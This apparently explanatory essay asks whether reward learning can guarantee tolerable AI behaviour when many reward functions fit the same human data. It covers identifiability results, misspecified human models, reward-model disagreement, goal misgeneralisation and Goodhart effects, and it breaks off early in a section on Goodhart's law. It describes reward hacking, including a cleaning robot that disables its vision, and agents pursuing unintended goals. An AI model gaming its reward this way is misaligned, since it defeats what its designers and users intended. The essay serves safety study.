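# Can an AI be guaranteed to act tolerably when nobody can predict which reward function it has learned?

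## What would it mean to guarantee a tolerable outcome?

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers its goal from human data, such as recordings of people doing a task or people's choices between two answers. The inferred goal takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers meaning better. Robotics researchers use reward learning, and so do the companies that train chatbots. Human data usually fit many reward functions equally well, which creates a problem for AI safety. The system ends up acting on one of these functions, and its designers cannot say in advance which one, or where it departs from what they wanted. To determine whether any method could make the result acceptable for every function the system might have learned, we first need to define "acceptable" and "every".

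### Reward functions and policies

A reward function scores an AI's behaviour, while a policy determines that behaviour by specifying how the AI acts in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. One policy it might learn is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off at or above it. Reinforcement learning finds such a policy by trial and error. The thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many attempts, shifts towards whatever earned more reward.

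The score of a policy π under a reward function R, written V(π; R), is its expected total reward, meaning the sum of the rewards over time, averaged over chance events. Later rewards often count for a little less. The same policy can score very differently under different reward functions. Holding a room at 70°F all winter scores very well under the thermostat's function but poorly under one that also counts the heating bill.

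The thermostat's reward function fits on one line, but few real tasks have one that simple. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that maximises the approximation without doing what people want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so disables its vision. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward function the AI acts on while scoring badly on the intended one. The intended reward function, written R*, would correctly express what the humans concerned want.

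### Learning the function from people

If people cannot write R* down, they may still be able to supply evidence about it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modeling as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The system learns a reward function from the user's feedback, then trains a policy to maximise that function.

One source of evidence is demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best available, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave three methods for doing this but noted that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal.

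Comparisons are the other main source, and learning from them goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The algorithm then fitted a reward function on the assumption that

P(human prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

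where r₁ and r₂ are the total learned rewards of the two clips. Equal totals give a 50 per cent chance and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, much as a gap in Elo ratings predicts the winner of a chess game. The algorithm kept adjusting the function to match the human choices while a second process trained the policy to maximise it. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

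Lambert describes the basic RLHF recipe for language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now only one stage of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, so the reward model is not the only thing that shapes a current chatbot.

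Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback, from either kind of data, as a constraint on the reward function. For example, the feedback "clip 1 is no better than clip 2" rules out every reward function that gives clip 1 a higher total than clip 2. They call the set of reward functions that satisfy every constraint the feasible set. "Candidate class" is a broader term for all the reward functions that the learning process might produce or that might be the intended one.

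### The guarantee as a formula

Write C for the candidate class, R̂ for the learned reward function, and π(R̂) for the policy the AI follows once it has learned R̂. The tolerability threshold τ is the lowest value, measured by R*, that still counts as acceptable. The guarantee is then:

V(π(R̂); R*) ≥ τ for every R̂ in C.

The guarantee is that, whichever reward function the AI learns, the resulting policy scores at or above the threshold under the intended one. The score is computed with the intended function R*, not the learned function R̂, so an AI can do very well by the function it learned and still fail. Since nobody knows R* exactly, to prove the guarantee a designer must prove it for every function in C that R* might be. The guarantee therefore covers pairs of functions, one learned and one intended.

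One way to set τ is to compare a policy with the best available one. Much of reinforcement learning theory does this and calls the shortfall regret. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), for example, defines a robot as ε-value aligned if its policy comes within ε of the best achievable value from every state. Regret does not separate disappointing results from harmful ones. If the best policy would gain 1,000 and the AI gains 100, the regret is 900, even though everyone is better off than before.

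Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a different baseline, the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. Performance above it is beneficial and performance below it is detrimental. Detrimental performance need not be catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline. To measure how bad detrimental performance is, they also use the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, roughly a world without the benefits of past and continuing human effort. In their small grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the value of the unrelated course of events is 0, so an agent that lowered the value to 3.9 would have undone about half of what people had gained.

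Setting τ at the baseline is strict, because it forbids minor harms such as a broken vase as well as catastrophes, but it is mathematically convenient. If we subtract from each candidate reward function the score it gives to doing nothing, its ranking of plans stays the same and the baseline becomes 0 under every candidate. Multiplying a candidate by a positive number then doesn't change which plans score at least 0, though it can greatly change an average across candidates.

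### Weaker promises

Most working guarantees in machine learning are weaker than this one. The method in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the expected loss at or below a tolerance that the user sets. It does this by using the record of a policy already known to be safe to limit how far a new policy may depart from it. Other guarantees hold with high probability. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes algorithms whose performance stays above a floor with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks both the floor and δ. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) gives the general form, which is to maximise expected return while limiting the probability of each kind of undesirable behaviour.

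A policy can have an average score above 0 and a high chance of a tolerable result, yet still fail the guarantee. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates for R*, and a policy scores 1 under 999 of them and −900 under the last. Its average is 0.099 and its chance of a tolerable result is 99.9 per cent, but it fails the guarantee because its score under the last candidate is intolerable. A policy can also have a good average when its result is more likely than not to be intolerable. For example, a 40 per cent chance of 10 and a 60 per cent chance of −1 give an average of 3.4.

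The stronger demand may not be reasonable. Leike and colleagues think that full trust in a system is impossible and unnecessary, and engineers in other fields accept small failure rates. But the failure rate is hard to establish here. Prinster and colleagues can bound a loss because the safe policy's record shows which actions broke the constraint, and no such record exists for R*. A probability over candidate functions would need a distribution over them, and Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, explain why one is hard to justify. The natural choice would favour simpler functions, but simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure a function's length, and changing the language can make a given function's probability as large or as small as one likes. Lazzati and Metelli consider the worst case for a related reason, since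 their setting supplies a set of candidates but no distribution over it.

Requiring a tolerable outcome under every candidate reward function is reasonable only if the set of candidates is, because one far-fetched candidate can make the requirement impossible to meet. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that for some problems even the best choice cannot bring the worst-case loss under a preset threshold. They suggest collecting more feedback or weakening the guarantee.

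### An uncertain AI and a settled AI

The formula does not specify what the AI itself does about the leftover uncertainty, and two quite different situations fit it.

An *uncertain AI* keeps the whole candidate class in view. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a small version. A designer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, because her training world contains none. Their robot treats her function as evidence about R*. The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the training world, as R* would judge it, and then reasons backwards to the functions Alice could have meant. One that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced identical behaviour in a world without lava, so both remain plausible, and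 the robot plans cautiously and goes round. A robot that takes the written function literally drives straight through. For an uncertain AI the guarantee needs only one good policy:

V(π; R) ≥ τ for every R in C.

How such an AI should pick π, for instance by planning for the worst candidate, is a separate problem.

A *settled AI* has one learned reward function and maximises it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this case. The designer conveys some information about the true reward function, the agent ends up with a proxy for it, and the agent follows whichever policy scores highest on the proxy. One of the paper's examples of a proxy is a reward model from RLHF. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods for learning from demonstrations and comparisons pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and optimise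 it as though it were R*. Even the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, which trained several reward predictors, maximised their average. It used their disagreement, a measure of its uncertainty, to choose which clips to show people, but not to make the agent more cautious.

The designers of a settled AI can run its reward model on any output they like, but they have no R* to check the resulting number against. The trained policy may also depart from the reward model, which is why Leike and colleagues treat the alignment of each separately. Testing can miss a disastrous error. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two railway switches and so can leave the junction in four states. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the state in which two trains collide, 0. The AI's reward function agrees on the first three but gives the collision 1.0. A test that permits disagreement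 on a quarter of the states lets this function through, and an AI that maximises it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues claim only that such functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

The guarantee is much harder to meet for a settled AI. An uncertain AI needs one policy that is tolerable across the class of reward functions. With a settled AI, every function in the class must lead to a tolerable policy, because the AI might have learned any of them. A settled AI also cannot hedge between goals, since it has only one. The designers have to add caution from outside, perhaps by limiting how hard the AI optimises or by giving people a way to stop and correct it.

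The distinction between an uncertain AI and a settled one is not entirely firm. Marklund and colleagues' paper on catastrophic performance argues that an AI should be judged by the designer's uncertainty, not its own, because the beliefs the designer built into it are part of what is being evaluated. If an uncertain AI's candidate class omits R*, its designers are in much the same position as those of a settled AI, however cautious it is across that class.

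### Four plans under four reward functions

Suppose a settled AI can choose among four plans, and the candidate class contains four reward functions, R1 to R4. The threshold is 0, which is the score for leaving things as they are.

| Plan | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest change | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Drastic plan A | 10 | −5 | 10 | −1 |
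| Drastic plan B | −20 | 10 | 1 | −1 |

An AI that learned R1 or R3 picks plan A, which scores 10 under either function. One that learned R4 does nothing. One that learned R2 picks plan B, which scores 10 under R2 but −20 under R1, if R1 was the intended function.

Pairing each function the AI might have learned with each that might be the intended one gives sixteen cases. Six of them end below the threshold of 0. If all sixteen were equally likely, the average result would be 1.125, so the average would be tolerable even though the guarantee failed. Lowering the threshold to −1 would make three of the six failures tolerable. The designers would have to lower it to −20 to make all six tolerable.

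Modest change does well under R1, R2 and R3 and loses one point under R4. But a drastic plan scores higher under all three of the first functions, and doing nothing scores higher under R4. A settled AI that maximises its learned function will therefore never choose modest change, whichever of the four it learned.

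## How many reward functions fit the same human data?

Real human data fit far more reward functions than the four in the example, and how many depends mostly on what designers assume about how people turn their wants into actions. If designers assume nothing, every reward function remains possible. Strong assumptions can rule out enough reward functions that the same behaviour is best under all the remaining ones, but any guarantee then depends on a claim about people that may be false.

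### Behaviour without a model of the person

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act optimally, or close to it. But people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs, and many of their mistakes are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an AI could learn about what someone wants if it did not know how rational that person was. They assumed that the AI knows the environment perfectly and knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Watching her for longer would teach the AI nothing, because it can already predict everything she does.

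We can model a person in two parts. The reward function R records what she wants. The planner p, which contains all her reasoning, habits and biases, turns a reward function into a policy, so her behaviour is the policy π = p(R). The AI knows π and has to infer both p and R.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. To prove it, they pick the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

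Opposite reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the planners are not silly. Suppose Alice is playing poker and her cards beat every hand Bob could hold except one unlikely one, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and his confidence has convinced her that he holds the one hand that beats hers. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both lead to a call. An observer could normally tell which she wanted by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they point out that the observer would interpret those occasions using many assumptions they already held about human psychology.

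### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists tend to choose the simplest of several theories that fit the same data, but an AI that did this to infer what a person wants could go wrong. Suppose Ana drinks five cups of coffee a day. A sensible reading is that she would like to drink less but doesn't, out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument yields four other readings that predict exactly the same behaviour.

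| Reading of Ana | Planner | Reward function | What an AI maximising that function would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Pursues her wants, with lapses | Less coffee is better | Help her cut down |
| Indifferent | Returns her actual behaviour, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Anything at all, since every outcome scores the same |
| Perfectly rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
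| Perfectly perverse | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Get her to do something else |
| Reversed | Flips the sign of the reward function, then plans as in the sensible reading | More coffee is better | Get her to drink more |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, rational and perverse pairs degenerate. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can apply a planner to a reward function and record the resulting behaviour, so no pair that fits Ana can be much simpler than her behaviour. A few extra lines of code can also turn a program that produces her behaviour into one that produces any of the degenerate pairs. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity, and a rule that ranks shorter programs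 higher will put them near the top.

The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person has to get thousands of such details right. It also has to make choices that her behaviour does not settle, such as how much of a price reflects the bias and how much reflects her liking for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments. They did prove that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum length, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

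The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, and showing this takes no conjecture. The two differ by only two minus signs, so their programs have about the same length, and the signs cancel, so both pairs predict the same behavior. Even a measure of simplicity that excluded the degenerate pairs would still have to separate a person's wants from their exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as a program for the behaviour itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent pair, because its reward function is 0 everywhere. Limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the rational and perverse pairs. Some people have proposed that the planner and reward function should be about equally complex, but using the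 indifferent pair in some situations and the rational pair in the rest can meet that condition.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, compares this result with physics. No experiment could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, but physicists don't need one, because both theories give the same predictions. Likewise, if two accounts of what a person wants predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour can never change their relative probability. The difference between them still matters, because an AI that maximises one set of wants will act very differently from an AI that maximises the other. A comment under the post gives the example of heroin. People who try it then behave as though they want it, so an AI might conclude that everyone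 wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake.

If every reward function stays in the class, a guarantee of tolerable behavior is unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever policy the AI then follows, its regret under some reward function in the class is at least half the worst possible.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People do manage to judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions which they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative, because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One such assumption would be that Ana's remark that she would like to cut down is evidence about her reward function, rather than one more piece of behaviour to explain. They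 also sketch another approach for the poker hand, which is to look inside Alice's decision process and see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. That requires knowing what the parts of the process mean, which is easy for a program with helpful variable names but very hard for a brain.

The choice of normative assumptions is not neutral. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An AI that adopted one group's assumptions would judge what everyone else wants the way that group does.

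A recent method for chatbots needs a similar assumption. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) learn a reward function together with each rater's reliability. They use Christiano and colleagues' formula but multiply the rewards by σ, the rater's reliability.

A rater with a positive σ tends to pick the better answer, and one with a negative σ tends to pick the worse. Reversing the sign of every reward and every σ leaves every probability unchanged, so preference data alone can't show which raters to trust. This is a small example of the reversed pair. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing part of the formula for σ in advance. Under some further conditions, they can then prove that their algorithm approaches the true rewards and put confidence intervals around its estimates.

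### What remains once the designers fix a model

Most reward learning makes its assumption about people at the outset, and the feasible set depends on which assumption that is. Lazzati and Metelli list the sets that follow from different assumptions about a demonstrator. Write V*(R) for the best score that any policy can achieve under R, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy. Then:

- if the demonstrator is optimal, the set is {R : V(π_E; R) = V*(R)};
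- if the demonstrator is within t of optimal, it is {R : V(π_E; R) ≥ V*(R) − t}.

The share of reward functions that fit a person's choice depends on how close to optimal we assume the choice is. Suppose she chooses A from three options, A, B and C, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so that the possible reward functions fill a cube. If she chooses optimally, A must score at least as high as B and C, and one third of the cube fits. If her choice may score up to 0.1 below the best option, 43 per cent fits. The share is 79 per cent for a margin of 0.5 and the whole cube for a margin of 1, where her choice rules out no reward function, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In the optimal case, learning that she also ranks B above C would reduce the share from a third to a sixth.

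If instead she chooses noisily, and the AI knows exactly how often she prefers each option, the feasible set is much smaller. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, preferring A to B 60 per cent of the time implies a reward gap of about 0.41, and preferring B to C 55 per cent of the time implies a gap of about 0.20. The feasible set is then a line, whose members differ only by a constant added to every option's reward, which changes no choice.

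Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) answered the same question for tasks with many steps in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the human. They describe the remaining ambiguity as the set of changes to the reward function that would leave the data the same. Two of these changes come up repeatedly.

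The first is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. This is like rewarding a robot for entering a room and penalizing it for leaving. Over any endless run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect, so the best policy stays the same.

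The other change applies when an action's outcome is random. Suppose pressing a button leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. A reward of 10 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y has the same average as 0 for X and 10 for Y, and only the average affects what a sensible agent does. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution.

Demonstrations from a person who picks better actions more often, with the noise described by the Boltzmann formula, determine the reward function up to these two changes. Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal person leave more ambiguity, because they show which action is best but not by how much. Comparisons between all possible clips, with Boltzmann noise in the answers, determine the reward of everything that can actually happen. Comparisons without noise leave more ambiguity because they show only the order of the clips, whereas with noise,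 how often someone picks the better clip also shows how much better it is.

Knowing how a person ranks outcomes may not be enough to determine which action is best. Suppose a person ranks outcome A above B above C, and the AI must choose between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, B is the better choice, since the gamble averages 1.5. If they are 3, 1 and 0, the gamble is better, even though the ranking is the same.

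Skalse and colleagues found that, apart from noiseless comparisons, nearly every data source they studied is enough for an AI to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Every reward function that fits the data then recommends behaviour that is optimal under the intended function. This is the most favourable result in this area, and it would guarantee tolerable behaviour whenever the best policy is itself tolerable.

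Reward functions that fit the same human data can disagree when the environment changes. Suppose a button leads to room X or room Y with equal chances, and the reward is 5 + k in X and 5 − k in Y. The average is 5 for every k, so k can't be inferred from the data. In a new environment where the button leads to X 60 per cent of the time, the average is 5 + 0.2k, which is 205 if k is 1,000 and −195 if k is −1,000. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ, a learned function that fits the old data perfectly can assign any value to an action in the new environment. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action as well as the action, and a limit on the size of rewards would shrink the range. But an AI that leaves the laboratory normally faces a change of environment.

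These results already assume unlimited data, so more data of the same kind would not reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources does reduce it whenever each source can distinguish reward functions that the other cannot. They suggest collecting data in several environments, because in a fixed environment most sources fail to distinguish the same reward functions.

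### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

All of these results assume that the designers have the right model of how a person's preferences lead to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no such model will ever be entirely right, because a complete one would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

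A designer who uses the wrong model of how people compare clips computes the wrong feasible set, and the intended reward function may not be in it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The usual formula assumes that people compare the rewards earned within each clip, so it favours the first, where nothing bad has happened yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second, and they propose that people judge how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. In their grid-world experiment, this model predicted human preferences better than the usual one and led to better policies.

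In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how much error a small mistake in the model of the human can cause in the learned reward function. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the error in the reward function by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

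An AI can infer the wrong reward function even when its model of the human is almost perfect. For any task with continuous actions, any data set, any assumed model of the human and any error size, however small, there is a possible human who differs from the model by less than that error in every situation, whose most likely actions are exactly the ones in the data, and for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. For example, suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter sets whether she likes low or high numbers. The AI sees her choose 0.99 and concludes that she likes high ones. But suppose people who like very low numbers are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny window around 0.99. The window is so narrow that they still almost never choose a number in it, so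 the model is very nearly perfect without this quirk. Yet a choice inside the window is strong evidence that she likes low numbers.

Hong and colleagues regard such humans as contrived, since the quirk has to fall on exactly the actions that appear in the data. They rule them out by assuming that the person's policy is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a reward has begun to make an action less popular, raising it further cannot make the action popular again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. They then prove that

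average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The bound is only useful if c is not too small, however. With a divergence of 0.05, the squared error is at most 0.05 if c is 2, but the limit is 1 if c is 0.1.

They tested the idea in grid worlds with simulated people who underestimated chance or cared too much about the near future, and then in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the assumed model of the players moved closer to how they really played, the error in the learned reward function fell, with no sign of a sudden, disastrous jump.

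These results are encouraging, but the unknown part of the reward function in these tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails, so the exceptions are not all contrived. They assumed that the data would identify the true parameters if the model of the human were right, so anyone relying on the bound has to account separately for the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues studied. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who uses the bound where its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad reward function without knowing it.

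### How far real reward models disagree

Developers can get a rough idea of how many reward functions fit the same preferences by training several reward models on them and comparing the results. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did this with about 50,000 pairs of answers. They partly trained one small language model as a reward model, froze it, then trained ten separate output layers on top of it with identical settings. They used the ten resulting models to score answers from four benchmark sets covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

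The variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14, and its mean was above 4 in every set. With a variance of 4, scores typically differ from their average by about two points. If the scores follow the usual preference formula, a two-point lead raises the chance that people prefer an answer from 50 to 88 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues found that the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially from model to model, so the spread was not just the harmless result of each model adding its own constant to every score. Since the ten models shared everything except the last layer, models trained separately from the start would probably disagree more.

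Two reward models can get almost the same benchmark score while failing on different questions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports retraining a reward model from five random starting points. The overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, varied by only about 0.011, but one component of the score varied by 0.072. The paper attributes the larger variation to how strongly a model's random starting point affects how well it captures subtle preferences.

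Reward models from different developers differ in their training data as well as by chance. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten leading open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are words or fragments of words, and each model's vocabulary has between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer, and the researchers concluded that reward models cannot be treated as interchangeable. They also found shared biases, including low scores for words that refer to certain identity groups, so agreement among reward models is weak evidence that they match the intended function.

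The disagreement affects what an AI learns to say. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which one reward model guides a language model's answers and another grades them. To measure how much the two might conflict, the researchers compared how reward models ranked 45 pairs of answers for each of 300 prompts. Skywork-Qwen disagreed with the grader, UltraRM-13B, about 10 per cent more than a related model, Skywork-Llama, did. So the researchers expected guidance from Skywork-Qwen to raise the grader's scores by less.

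### Goals that differ from the training reward

Designers could have the right reward function and still not know what goal their AI will pursue. Training rewards an agent for what it does in the training environment, and many different goals may lead to the same behaviour there. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function it trained on.

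*Institutional AI* (2026) describes the classic case of CoinRun, a platform video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. The agents learned to head right rather than to seek the coin. The paper also describes Gopher, a language model that had learned to ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. It asked a needless question even when the expression had no unknowns.

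*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested agents on levels where the true goal and a tempting substitute require different behavior. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys probably overvalues keys. Across the games, agents that performed poorly on the true goal were still skilled enough to pursue the substitute.

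Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They trained agents for three million steps to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each agent on a second object for another three million. With four shapes and three colours, this gave 108 agents. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs of each of the 276 possible pairings.

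The agents' preferences were largely consistent, even though nothing in the training determined these choices. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairings to give each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings. For 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with about half for guessing. In effect, each agent had its own reward function over objects, which was not simply the one from its latest training stage.

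Agents trained on a single object usually valued its shape more than its colour. Preferences learned in the first stage persisted through the second, even when the second goal did not share the preferred feature. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and hardly learned to value the new one. For example, an agent trained on blue crosses and then on red crosses would tend to like crosses strongly and red only a little. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Companies also train chatbots in several stages, some designed specifically to shape the system's values, so knowing only the last stage may not help much in predicting what the system will pursue.

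Brown and Young also found that the outcome is partly predictable. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent's preferences as a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them to increase reward. Given only the training history, it predicted the agents' choices well, even for new kinds of training sequence. In principle, designers could use such predictions to shrink the candidate class without new human data. But in these mazes, everything an agent could want was a combination of a few shapes and colours, and nobody has a comparably short list of what a language model could want.

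## How close to the intended reward function must the learned one be?

Human data rarely determine the intended reward function exactly, so the learned one will usually be wrong somewhere. The harm depends on where the errors are and how strongly the AI optimises. An error that looks negligible on average can determine what a strong optimiser does, while a larger error spread evenly over all policies may do very little harm.

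### Small errors on every policy

Suppose the learned score of every policy lies within e of its intended score. Let π̂ be the best policy under the learned function R̂, and π* the best policy under R*. Then:

V(π̂; R*) ≥ V(π̂; R̂) − e ≥ V(π*; R̂) − e ≥ V(π*; R*) − 2e.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π̂ under R̂. So the AI's regret is at most 2e, however capable it is. The regret can equal 2e. If e is 1, for example, the best plan might be worth 10 and another plan 8, while both have a learned score of 9. An AI that picks the worse plan then has a regret of 2.

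If any two reward functions in a class score every policy within e of each other, the best policy under one scores at most 2e below the best policy under any other. It is therefore guaranteed to be tolerable under all of them if the best policy under each beats the tolerability threshold by at least 2e. The four-plan example is far from meeting these conditions. Plan B scores −20 under R1 and 10 under R2, so e is 30, and a guarantee of losing no more than 60 is useless when the best plans score 10.

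Scores are totals over time, so small errors at each step can add up. If the reward for each step is wrong by up to 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total can be wrong by up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in another state. If the learned function also gives M/20 for each step spent in a state that helps the agent reach the goal, staying there earns more on average than pursuing the goal, so the agent never leaves.

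Two reward functions can differ greatly and still rank policies the same way, as when one is a potential-shaped version of the other. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that ignore any such difference. Each distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small. Getting that close may be hard, since Marklund and colleagues argue that a very capable agent would need an astronomical amount of information about the intended reward function.

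### Small errors on average

Designers usually measure a learned function's average error on a sample, which is much easier than checking every policy, but a small average error does not provide a guarantee like the one above. Suppose the learned function scores all but one of a million plans correctly. The others are worth between 0 and 10, while the misjudged plan is worth −50 but gets a score of 50. That error of 100 adds only 0.0001 to the average, yet an AI that compares all the plans will choose the misjudged one.

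The more plans the AI considers, the more likely it is to find the bad one. If it draws plans at random and keeps the one it rates highest, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the bad plan in 1,000 draws, 63 per cent in a million and 99.995 per cent in 10 million. A designer who checks 1,000 random plans will almost certainly see a perfect score.

Chatbot developers sometimes use a kind of search called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the reward model scores the chosen answer above an ordinary one with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99 per cent for n = 100. But regret under the intended function can grow roughly as the square root of n times the reward model's average squared error. For a fixed average error, quadrupling the number of answers can therefore double the regret.

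### When extreme scores come from extreme errors

These are cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure grows less reliable once people or machines start optimising for it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when the law holds. Both groups treat the learned score as the intended score plus an error, and examine what happens as selection for a high learned score gets stricter.

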